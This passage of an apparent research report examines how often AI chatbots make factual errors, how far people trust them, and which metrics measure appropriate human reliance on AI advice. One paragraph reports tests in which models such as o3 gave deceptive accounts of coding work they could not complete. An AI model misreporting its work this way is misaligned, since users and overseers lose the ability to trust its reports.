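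The most relevant figures are in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, under *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the responses for factual errors. The grader found at least one major error in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 11.6% from gpt-5-main. Among models that reason before answering, the share was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

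The same model can be far less reliable on other questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer 40% of the time when it couldn't search the web. One user might reasonably say it is right about half the time and another that it is nearly always right, because they ask it different things.

The everyday error rate is hard to follow beyond 2025. According to Aigazine, OpenAI later reported major errors in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses and 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The original card gave 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, so numbers from different cards aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tested its more recent models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Because OpenAI chose conversations in which errors were especially likely, these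 tests show that the models improved but don't measure how often they are wrong in normal use.

AI summaries in Google's search results have also become more accurate. Oumi, an AI company, tested them on SimpleQA questions for The New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that they were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that people don't search for such things and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Google's models score about the same on a corrected version of the test. That answers the objection about wrong reference answers, but the corrected version draws on the same questions, so it doesn't address whether they resemble real searches. SimpleQA is meant to be difficult, so the summaries may do better on ordinary searches.

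But the summaries also became harder to check. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. About 54% of all summaries were both correct and fully supported in the first round (85% × 63%), and about 40% in the second (91% × 44%). Someone who trusts the summaries less because the links don't support them is responding to a real change, even though the answers are correct more often.

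Progress is least clear in news. The BBC had journalists rate answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in two rounds about six months apart. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 and 237 answers, that drop could be due to chance. The share with a significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing and missing context, fell from 51% to 37%, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The true improvement may be larger, since the first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, but it ran on GPT-4o both times, so there was little reason to expect improvement.

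NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) suggests the opposite. Leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers having their chatbots answer more prompts and giving them web access.

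| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

(The debunking figures are what remains after subtracting the other two categories.) Whether the chatbots became more reliable depends on how a user treats a refusal. Someone who counts it as a failure now gets a good answer 14 percentage points more often, but someone who would have taken it as a cue to look elsewhere now gets a false answer more often.

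A difference between two months is also weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated a false claim or declined to answer 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% in July. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026, in a test based on only ten claims. NewsGuard builds its questions around misinformation, so its percentages are probably much higher than the error rate for news questions in general.

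Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* may eventually provide a better trend. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated facts as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Full Fact plans to publish further rounds over the next year.

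The table collects the measurements that someone has repeated or made on two generations of a model.

| Type of error | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Major error in an ordinary ChatGPT response (OpenAI) | 20.6% (GPT-4o) | 11.6% (gpt-5-main) |
| The same, for reasoning models (OpenAI) | 22.0% (o3) | 4.8% (gpt-5-thinking) |
| Google AI summary without the right answer (The Decoder) | 15% (October 2025) | 9% (February 2026) |
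| Significant accuracy problem in a news answer (EBU and BBC) | 31% (December 2024) | 25% (May and June 2025) |
| False news claim repeated (NewsGuard) | 18% (August 2024) | 35% (August 2025) |

### How accurate people think AI is

To compare belief with reliability, a survey would have to ask something like "Out of 100 factual questions you put to this chatbot, how many does it get right?" Quinnipiac and Stack Overflow don't ask for a number. Warren, Eser and colleagues came closer by asking users to rate the accuracy of chatbot responses they had seen. The average rating was 3.39 out of 5.

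That rating can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody told respondents to treat 1 as never right and 5 as always right. On that scale, 3.39 would correspond to about 60%, well below what OpenAI measured for GPT-4o, but someone who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten might easily choose 4. The survey also covers only one date, so it can't show a trend.

The same people rated chatbots 3.14 for trustworthiness, a quarter of a point lower than for accuracy, so trust and perceived accuracy are different. Other considerations, perhaps including privacy or the company's motives, may explain the difference. A fall in the trust rating wouldn't necessarily mean people thought the answers had become less accurate.

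Averages near the middle of a scale can also hide people who are wrong in opposite directions. In separate BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. At about the same time, 20% of the answers in the EBU and BBC's larger international test had significant accuracy problems. Complete trust was therefore too much, at least for news, and a loss of trust would have improved these people's calibration, but the same loss could have worsened calibration among people who already hardly ever trusted AI.

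Some evidence suggests that people's opinions respond to errors when they learn about them. Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Labels showing sources or the chatbot's confidence slightly changed what people thought of it, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. This supports the first reading's account of how people correct themselves. It also suggests why opinions could lag behind in real life, where often nobody tells people whether an answer was right.

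### When trust falls but reliance does not

People's trust in AI can become better calibrated without making them more careful about relying on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that falls in reported trust don't consistently bring comparable changes in reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, after people saw an AI adviser make errors, their trust ratings fell more than their reliance did, and they continued to over-rely on it. In another study, describing a decision as riskier affected stated trust more than behavior.

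The six studies provide weak support for a general rule. Only Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and none of the studies formally compared people's expectations with the system's performance.

When an AI becomes less accurate, people can be right to trust it less but rely on it about as much as before. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time by herself and can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong. If the AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, she should trust it less but still accept every answer, because it is still more accurate than she is.

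The review's conclusion makes both readings matter less in practice. If people have corrected an inflated opinion of AI but still accept its wrong answers, as some students did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, their better calibration protects them less than we might hope. If people now underestimate AI but keep using it much as before, they miss fewer good answers than their stated distrust suggests.

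### Where each reading fits

The first reading plausibly fits experienced developers, at least in 2025, because they can quickly test the code AI gives them. They also had reasons to doubt their tools. In its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI set coding tasks that the models couldn't complete, for example because they lacked network access. The older o3 gave a deceptive account of its work in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke such behaviour, so the rates in normal work would be much lower. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey closed in June, before GPT-5 came out, so the distrust developers reported can't have come from failing to notice that GPT-5 was better.

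By late 2026, the same distrust could be out of date. In OpenAI's newer tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. Stack Overflow's reworded 2026 question can't show whether developers' opinions kept up. To find out whether developers became better calibrated, researchers would need to compare developers' estimates of how often AI-written code works with tests of that code on the tasks developers actually give AI.

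The second reading best fits people who hardly ever trust AI with ordinary factual questions. If Quinnipiac's most sceptical respondents in March 2026 were thinking of such questions rather than fake videos, they were too pessimistic, since even GPT-4o made no major error in about four responses out of five. Their opinion could have become less accurate without falling, because the models improved.

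Whether falling trust in AI for news means better calibration depends on the kind of question people ask it. In the EBU and BBC's test, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Someone who became more sceptical of AI on breaking stories but stayed confident in it on settled facts would be better calibrated, but a poll about AI in general would show only that her trust had fallen.

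Health is the hardest case to judge. In Warren, Eser and colleagues' experiment, people were sceptical of medical answers however they were labelled. Models have improved a great deal on clinicians' questions, so people may increasingly underestimate them, but scores on the general test have stayed flat, so it is unclear how much ordinary health advice has improved. The stakes also affect how much someone should rely on an answer. A man who thinks a chatbot is right about medicine doses 75% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time, is badly calibrated, but he should still check the dose before he takes the pills because a wrong one could harm him.

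## Metrics that would show appropriate reliance

To judge whether people rely on an AI system appropriately, a researcher needs to know how often they accept its right outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. No single percentage captures both. The researcher also needs to know how good people's own answers are, how much harm a mistake does and how long a check takes. Most metrics in use leave out some of this, and the same behaviour can look cautious on one metric and reckless on another.

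### Counting agreements and switches

Suppose Ines answers 100 yes-or-no questions under the two-step protocol, with advice from an AI system that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
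| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

She never abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. The advice raised her accuracy from 62% to 77%, though she would have scored 80% by accepting every AI answer. The next table shows her scores on the most common metrics and the number of studies that used each one, out of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

| Metric | Formula | Ines | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
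| Accuracy | Right final answers / all answers | 77% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 79% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / first answers that differed from the AI's | 50% | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong AI answers accepted / wrong AI answers | 55% | 13 |
| Under-reliance rate | Right AI answers rejected / right AI answers | 15% | 8 |
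| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice | 60% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice | 75% | 9 |

The cruder metrics are probably more common than these counts suggest, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

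The agreement fraction is a poor measure of reliance because it ignores first answers. Ines already agreed with the AI on 58 questions before she saw its advice, so most of her 79 matches would have occurred without it. The switch fraction excludes those questions but counts good and bad switches equally. When Ines switched, she corrected 18 wrong answers and replaced 3 correct ones with wrong ones. Her switch fraction would still be 50% if those two numbers were reversed.

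For numerical answers, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Weight of advice is the distance between a person's first and final estimates, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.) If an analyst first estimates a market at €2 billion, a chatbot suggests €3 billion and she settles on €2.25 billion, the weight is 0.25. It would be 0.25 whether the true figure was €2 billion or €3 billion, so it doesn't show whether she should have moved. Because the formula uses absolute values, it would also be 0.25 if she had moved away from the advice, to €1.75 billion. An average of 0.5 could come from people who always split the difference or from people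 who adopt the advice fully half the time and ignore it otherwise.

Over-reliance rates look more informative, but researchers calculate them in different ways, so comparing them across studies requires checking the denominators first. Ines ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 11 of the 20 questions it got wrong, a rate of 55%. On 8 of those 11, her own first answer had been the same mistake. Counting only the 12 questions where her first answer was right, she followed the AI's wrong advice on 3, or 25%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 3 by all 42 disagreements, which gives 7%.

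### Correcting oneself and standing firm

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two metrics, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, to separate the influence of AI advice from coincidental agreement. Both leave out questions on which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because reliance can't be inferred from those cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. A person with a perfect score on both would correct every wrong first answer when the AI was right and never abandon a right one when the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues think hardly anyone will achieve this in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

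The researchers tried the metrics on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
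| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting led people to correct more of their mistakes, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant, and there was no detectable loss in self-reliance. Stated trust barely differed between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

People without highlighting switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished the two. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that this group could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but these people kept most of their right answers because they usually kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

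A simple test for this is to add relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who switches at random in 29% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 29% and a relative self-reliance of about 71%, and the sum for a random switcher is about 100% whatever the rate. The sum is 101% for the first group, 108% for the second and 135% for Ines. The test can't be applied to studies that report only one of the two figures.

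Schemmer and colleagues also propose a threshold under which reliance is appropriate if a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither of their groups met it. The threshold seems too strict. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, someone who can't spot a much better system's errors should accept all its advice. Her performance would then match the AI's, so she would miss the threshold even though her strategy was sensible.

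### The dominance view

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from the influence that a system exerts on people's judgment, which they call technological dominance. It has a harmful part, automation bias, and a beneficial part, which they call algorithm appreciation. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, develop the idea into a longer list of metrics. Two of them describe how often people change their answers and whether the changes help:

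dominance strength = changed answers / all recommendations

dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) / changed answers

Ines changed 21 of 100 answers, so her dominance strength is 0.21. Her orientation is (18 − 3) / 21 = 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither figure includes the 12 correct recommendations she rejected, because she didn't change her answers in those cases.

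Two further metrics, both odds ratios, deal with people who keep their answers. For *self-anchoring bias*, let a be the number of wrong first answers that someone keeps against right advice, b the number that she corrects, and N the number of all decisions:

self-anchoring bias = [a / (N − a)] / [b / (N − b)]

Ines kept 12 wrong answers and corrected 18, which gives 0.62. A value above 1 would mean that she kept more than she corrected. Automation bias uses the same formula, where a is the number of right answers she gave up for wrong advice and b is the number of right answers she kept. Her automation bias is 0.31.

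Campagner and colleagues applied these metrics to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. For MRI scans, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so when the AI was right, clinicians must have kept their own wrong answers several times as often as they corrected them. Agreement rates between clinicians and AI, which were as high as 81% and suggested heavy reliance, did not reveal this pattern.

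They prefer such ratios partly because Schemmer and colleagues' rates use only some of the decisions, which makes the rates less certain. This is true, but an odds ratio doesn't solve the problem. Ines's automation bias of 0.31 is close to 3/9, the number of right answers she gave up divided by the number she kept. It depends on the same 12 decisions as her relative self-reliance, and including the other 88 in the formula adds almost no information about how she handles wrong advice.

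Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's answer and the final answer. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two use the dominance view. The same event has different names under the three approaches.

| What happened | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
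| Wrong first answer, switched to right advice | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong first answer, kept against right advice | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right first answer, switched to wrong advice | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Person and AI both wrong, answer kept | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
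| Person and AI both right, answer kept | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The first row is the most confusing, because "over-reliance" elsewhere always means an error. The fourth row matters more in practice. If a chatbot confirms a mistake the analyst had already made, it hasn't changed her mind, but it may have stopped her from checking. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance even if she ignored the chatbot, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it even if the confirmation did harm.

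### Separating discernment from willingness

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their general willingness to accept outputs. It assumes that each output seems more or less believable to the person, and that they accept any output above some cut-off. Right outputs seem more believable on average, but some wrong outputs seem more believable than some right ones.

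Let H be the share of right outputs that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between how believable right and wrong outputs seem on average. A person with d′ = 0 cannot tell them apart. The second number, the *criterion* (*c*), measures how strict the person's cut-off for accepting an output is. Someone with a negative *c* tends to accept outputs, and someone with a positive *c* tends to reject them.

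Ana accepted her chatbot's answers at random, so her d′ is 0 despite her perfect calibration. Ben accepted 70 of 80 right answers and 0 of 20 wrong ones, so his F is zero and his d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of outputs. Ben's H then becomes 70.5/81 and his F becomes 0.5/21, which gives a d′ of about 3.1.

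Suppose an AI system answers 100 open-ended questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while User B accepts 70% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Each user redoes the questions whose answers they reject.

| | Accepts everything | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
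| All answers accepted | 100 | 84 | 58 |
| d′ | – | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| c | – | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Final answers right, if the user's own accuracy is 60% | 80 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Final answers right, if the user's own accuracy is 80% | 80 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

A's d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.6) = 1.28 − 0.25 ≈ 1.0, and B's is z(0.7) − z(0.1) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8. B is clearly better at spotting wrong answers, but ends up slightly behind A if both get 60% right when they redo a question, and well ahead if both get 80% right.

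B rejects 26 more answers than A does, and 16 of those were right. To finish with more right answers than A, B must answer more than 16 of those 26 questions correctly, which requires an accuracy above 16/26, or about 62%. Better discrimination therefore improves the final results only when people can replace the answers they reject with sufficiently accurate ones.

In general, if p is the AI's accuracy and q is the user's own:

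final accuracy = pH + q[p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The first term covers the right answers the user accepts, and the second covers everything they redo. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for people who answer before seeing the advice. The paper also finds that a lenient criterion helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

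Both formulas assume that a person does equally well on the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. But questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If both users answer correctly on 60% of the questions the AI got right but only 40% of the ones it got wrong, A ends with 80 right answers and B with 77.6, so B would have done better to accept every AI answer.

The type of question matters too. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) study tasks with two possible answers, where overriding a recommendation always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. With the same acceptance rates on yes-or-no questions, A would get 72 + 8 = 80 right and B would get 56 + 18 = 74. A researcher using two-choice questions could therefore conclude that B should accept more answers, even though B's caution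 would help in work where rejecting an answer means looking it up.

### How much better a person could have done

With 60% accuracy of their own, A and B finish with nearly the same score for opposite reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues warn about this pattern: two changes to a system can seem equally effective when one makes people override it more often and the other less often. Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out what went wrong. They compare a person's score with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would have achieved with the same information, using four quantities:

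- P is the person's own score.
- R is the rational decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to accept the AI's answer as often as the person did but chooses the best occasions.
- R₀ is the better of two simple strategies, always following the AI and never following it.

They then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

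discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P) / (R − R₀)

The first part comes from accepting too many or too few answers, and the second from accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues apply this to cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, but it also works for A and B. An ideal user who could always tell whether the AI was right would accept 80 answers and redo 20, for a score of 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 92. If they had to accept 84 answers, as A did, 4 of those would be wrong and they would score 80 + 0.6 × 16 = 89.6. If they could accept only 58, as B did, they would score 58 + 0.6 × 42 = 83.2.

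| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 92 | 92 |
| Ideal user who accepts as many answers as this one | 89.6 | 83.2 |
| This user | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Lost by accepting too many or too few | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Lost by accepting the wrong ones | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Always accepting the AI's answer scores 80, so good judgment could add at most 12 right answers. A's reliance loss is 2.4/12, or 20%, and her discrimination loss is 67%. B's reliance loss is 73% and his discrimination loss is 17%, so B mostly needs to accept the AI's answers more often. Persuading A to trust the system less would recover at most 2.4 of the 10.4 answers she loses, because her main problem is telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

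No real user could always tell when the AI was right, so a fair benchmark has to depend on the clues they had. Suppose A could go only by topic, and the AI was right on 90% of 80 history questions and 40% of 20 questions about local matters. Her best strategy would be to accept all the history answers and redo the rest, getting 12 of the other 20 right herself. That gives 72 + 12 = 84 right answers instead of 92, so her 81.6 is close to the best she could do. In real experiments each question is different, so researchers can't easily work out how much the available clues could have helped. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for the benchmark, which uses hindsight much as the ideal user does, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases together. Their conclusions held under both.

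Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept the AI's answers more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the gap between their performance and the rational decision-maker's came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people spot the cases where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust. If this result is typical, even a perfect measure of average trust would miss most of what lowers performance.

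The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, concerned fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the participants' judgment. In such a case people should nearly always accept the AI's advice, so measuring how well they discriminate makes little sense. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. So the two-step protocol can change the behaviour that researchers use it to measure.

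Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition covers following right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level, which is only a rate, but not of the two losses, because a person's score drops whenever she accepts a wrong answer in place of her own right one. A more serious limitation is that the framework applies only when people choose between their own answer and the AI's. It does not yet cover someone who settles on a number in between, or who keeps half of a chatbot's paragraph and rewrites the rest.

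### Stakes and the cost of checking

So far every mistake has counted the same and redoing a question has cost nothing. Signal detection theory can take stakes into account through the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best cut-off, which in simplified form says to reject an output if the signs of error are at least β times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one:

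β = (share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right output / cost of accepting a wrong one)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, β is 4. A person should then reject an answer only if what she notices about it is more than four times as typical of wrong answers as of right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, β falls to 0.2, and she should reject an answer even if what she notices is almost five times as typical of right answers as of wrong ones. On this view, over-reliance means using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

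Suppose A and B each get 80% of questions right on their own and take 20 minutes to redo a question. As before, a wrong figure wastes ten minutes in an internal draft and a hundred hours in a share prospectus.

| | Accepts everything | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent redoing questions | 0 hours | 5.3 hours | 14 hours |
| Final answers wrong | 20 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Total cost for internal drafts | 3.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 15.7 hours |
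| Total cost for prospectuses | 2,000 hours | 1,525 hours | 1,054 hours |

For drafts, the user who accepts everything does best, although that behaviour would score worst of the three on every metric of discrimination. For prospectuses, B's caution saves hundreds of hours. A does best only if an error leads to between about 67 and 108 minutes of lost time.

People can also check an answer before they decide whether to accept it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, score such decisions by *regret*, which is the expected loss from the choice someone made minus the expected loss from the best available choice. A check is worthwhile only if it could change what the person does next and the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. An analyst gains nothing by asking a second chatbot about a market figure if she would paste the first chatbot's figure regardless of the second's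 answer.

Chu and Huang studied how seven language models, not people, decided when to rely on, test or help imperfect partners. In the 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, the models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial that lowered expected losses by 0.046. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios.

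Researchers could score people the same way. This would correct a bias in the usual metrics, which give full credit for catching an error no matter how long the search took. But Chu and Huang could calculate regret exactly only because they had invented the scenarios and knew the probability and value of every outcome. To score an analyst at work, someone would have to estimate how likely an error in her report was and how much harm it would do, and the score would be only as accurate as those estimates.

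### What the metrics require

Researchers can calculate the agreement fraction, the switch fraction, the weight of advice and dominance strength without knowing which answers are right. The other metrics require that knowledge, so they can't be used for much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to change careers or how to word a difficult message. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the metrics come from tasks with fixed answers that people can accept or reject, and that researchers have hardly explored alternatives for generative AI. For factual text, researchers can count individual statements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* does this by planting unsupported statements among true ones and recording which ones a person corrects.

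Even a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the results. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of the 80 questions the AI got right, and B rightly accepts the AI's answer on all 5. B then appears to accept 7 of 25 wrong answers instead of 2 of 20, and B's d′ drops from 1.8 to about 1.05.

Researchers also need many AI errors to measure how people handle them. If the AI gets only 20 of 100 questions wrong, the margin of error on d′ is about 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so the difference between them could be due to chance. As AI systems improve, natural errors become rarer and experiments need more questions. Researchers can instead choose more questions that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they used a model that was 86% accurate overall but right on only half the questions they showed people. But people may become more suspicious of a system that is wrong this often, and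 β depends on the error rate, so the best criterion in the experiment isn't the best one in ordinary use.

The two-step protocol has drawbacks. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, in many real decisions people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Without a first answer, researchers can still calculate d′ and the traditional error rates, but not relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

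Finally, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, mostly crowd workers or other lay people, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most measured single encounters, so they can't show how reliance develops as someone gets to know a system. The stakes were often tiny. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, paid 12 cents for each hotel review that a participant judged correctly. These limits matter for the metrics because the value of rejecting an answer depends on how well a person can replace it and how serious an error would be. An accountant checking a chatbot's tax advice differs from a crowd worker in both respects, and may also have a different d′.

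## Measuring reliance outside the laboratory

Nobody has yet measured how much of a workforce's or a country's reliance on AI is warranted. Pollsters can ask thousands of people how often they check AI's output, and AI companies can see what millions of users do after receiving it, but neither usually knows which outputs were wrong. Researchers who plant errors know which outputs are wrong, but they have mostly tested small or unusual groups on artificial tasks. A yearly poll could avoid both problems by paying a representative sample to judge real AI outputs already known to be right or wrong.

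| Source | What researchers observe | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about checking | What people remember and admit | Actual behaviour, and which outputs were wrong |
| Usage logs | What people type, click and approve in one product | Checks made elsewhere, and which outputs were wrong |
| Verification experiments | Which sources people open before accepting an answer | Ordinary stakes and a representative sample |
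| Seeded errors | Whether people catch a known error as they work | Errors of a natural kind and frequency |

### What people say about checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

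The 66% is a share of people, not of outputs. It combines 42% who said they did this at least sometimes with 24% who said they did it rarely. In the same survey, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always, and 4% said they never do. Someone who checks nine outputs in ten and answers truthfully can be in both the 66% and the 56%. If everyone in the 66% skipped one check in ten and nobody else skipped any, about 7% of outputs would go unchecked.

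The survey can't show whether skipping a check was a mistake. An employee who accepts AI's wording for a lunch invitation without checking it counts the same as one who forwards an AI summary of a contract without reading it. A question about harm comes closer to measuring this. In response, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but people can report only the mistakes they noticed. The University of Melbourne and KPMG also warn that employees may have understated their careless use, even in an anonymous survey, because it is embarrassing.

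Survey researchers found that trust in AI at work fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 in the 17 countries they surveyed both times. They attribute the decline to a healthy adjustment as employees ran into errors. That is plausible, but nobody measured whether these employees had become better at catching errors.

Asking about one recent task should give more accurate answers than asking about work in general. Hou and colleagues (2025) did this with a questionnaire that people fill in after solving a problem with generative AI. As Verí describes, they identified four kinds of use in 800 responses (reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative) and confirmed them in two further sets of 730 and 1,173. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) explains that cautious use means recognising and reacting to AI's errors. Thoughtless use means pasting in the task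 as given and adopting the output without major changes. Reflective use roughly corresponds to deliberate use, and collaborative use involves working with other people.

These categories can distinguish between two people who use AI equally often and trust it equally, which a trust question cannot do. But someone who misses every error has nothing to report under cautious use, and thoughtless use may be sensible for a task that AI nearly always gets right. The categories also depend on the activity: the questionnaire for academic writing added a category for handing over tasks such as rephrasing and condensing, and dropped the collaborative category.

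People are poor judges of their own knowledge of AI. Verí combined three studies and found a correlation of 0.055 between how much people said they knew and how well they did on a test. Questions about specific habits may work better. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use. In a fact-checking task, people who scored higher on the scale checked more and judged claims more accurately. Self-reports of checking may therefore be useful if researchers first test them against behaviour.

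### What logs record and miss

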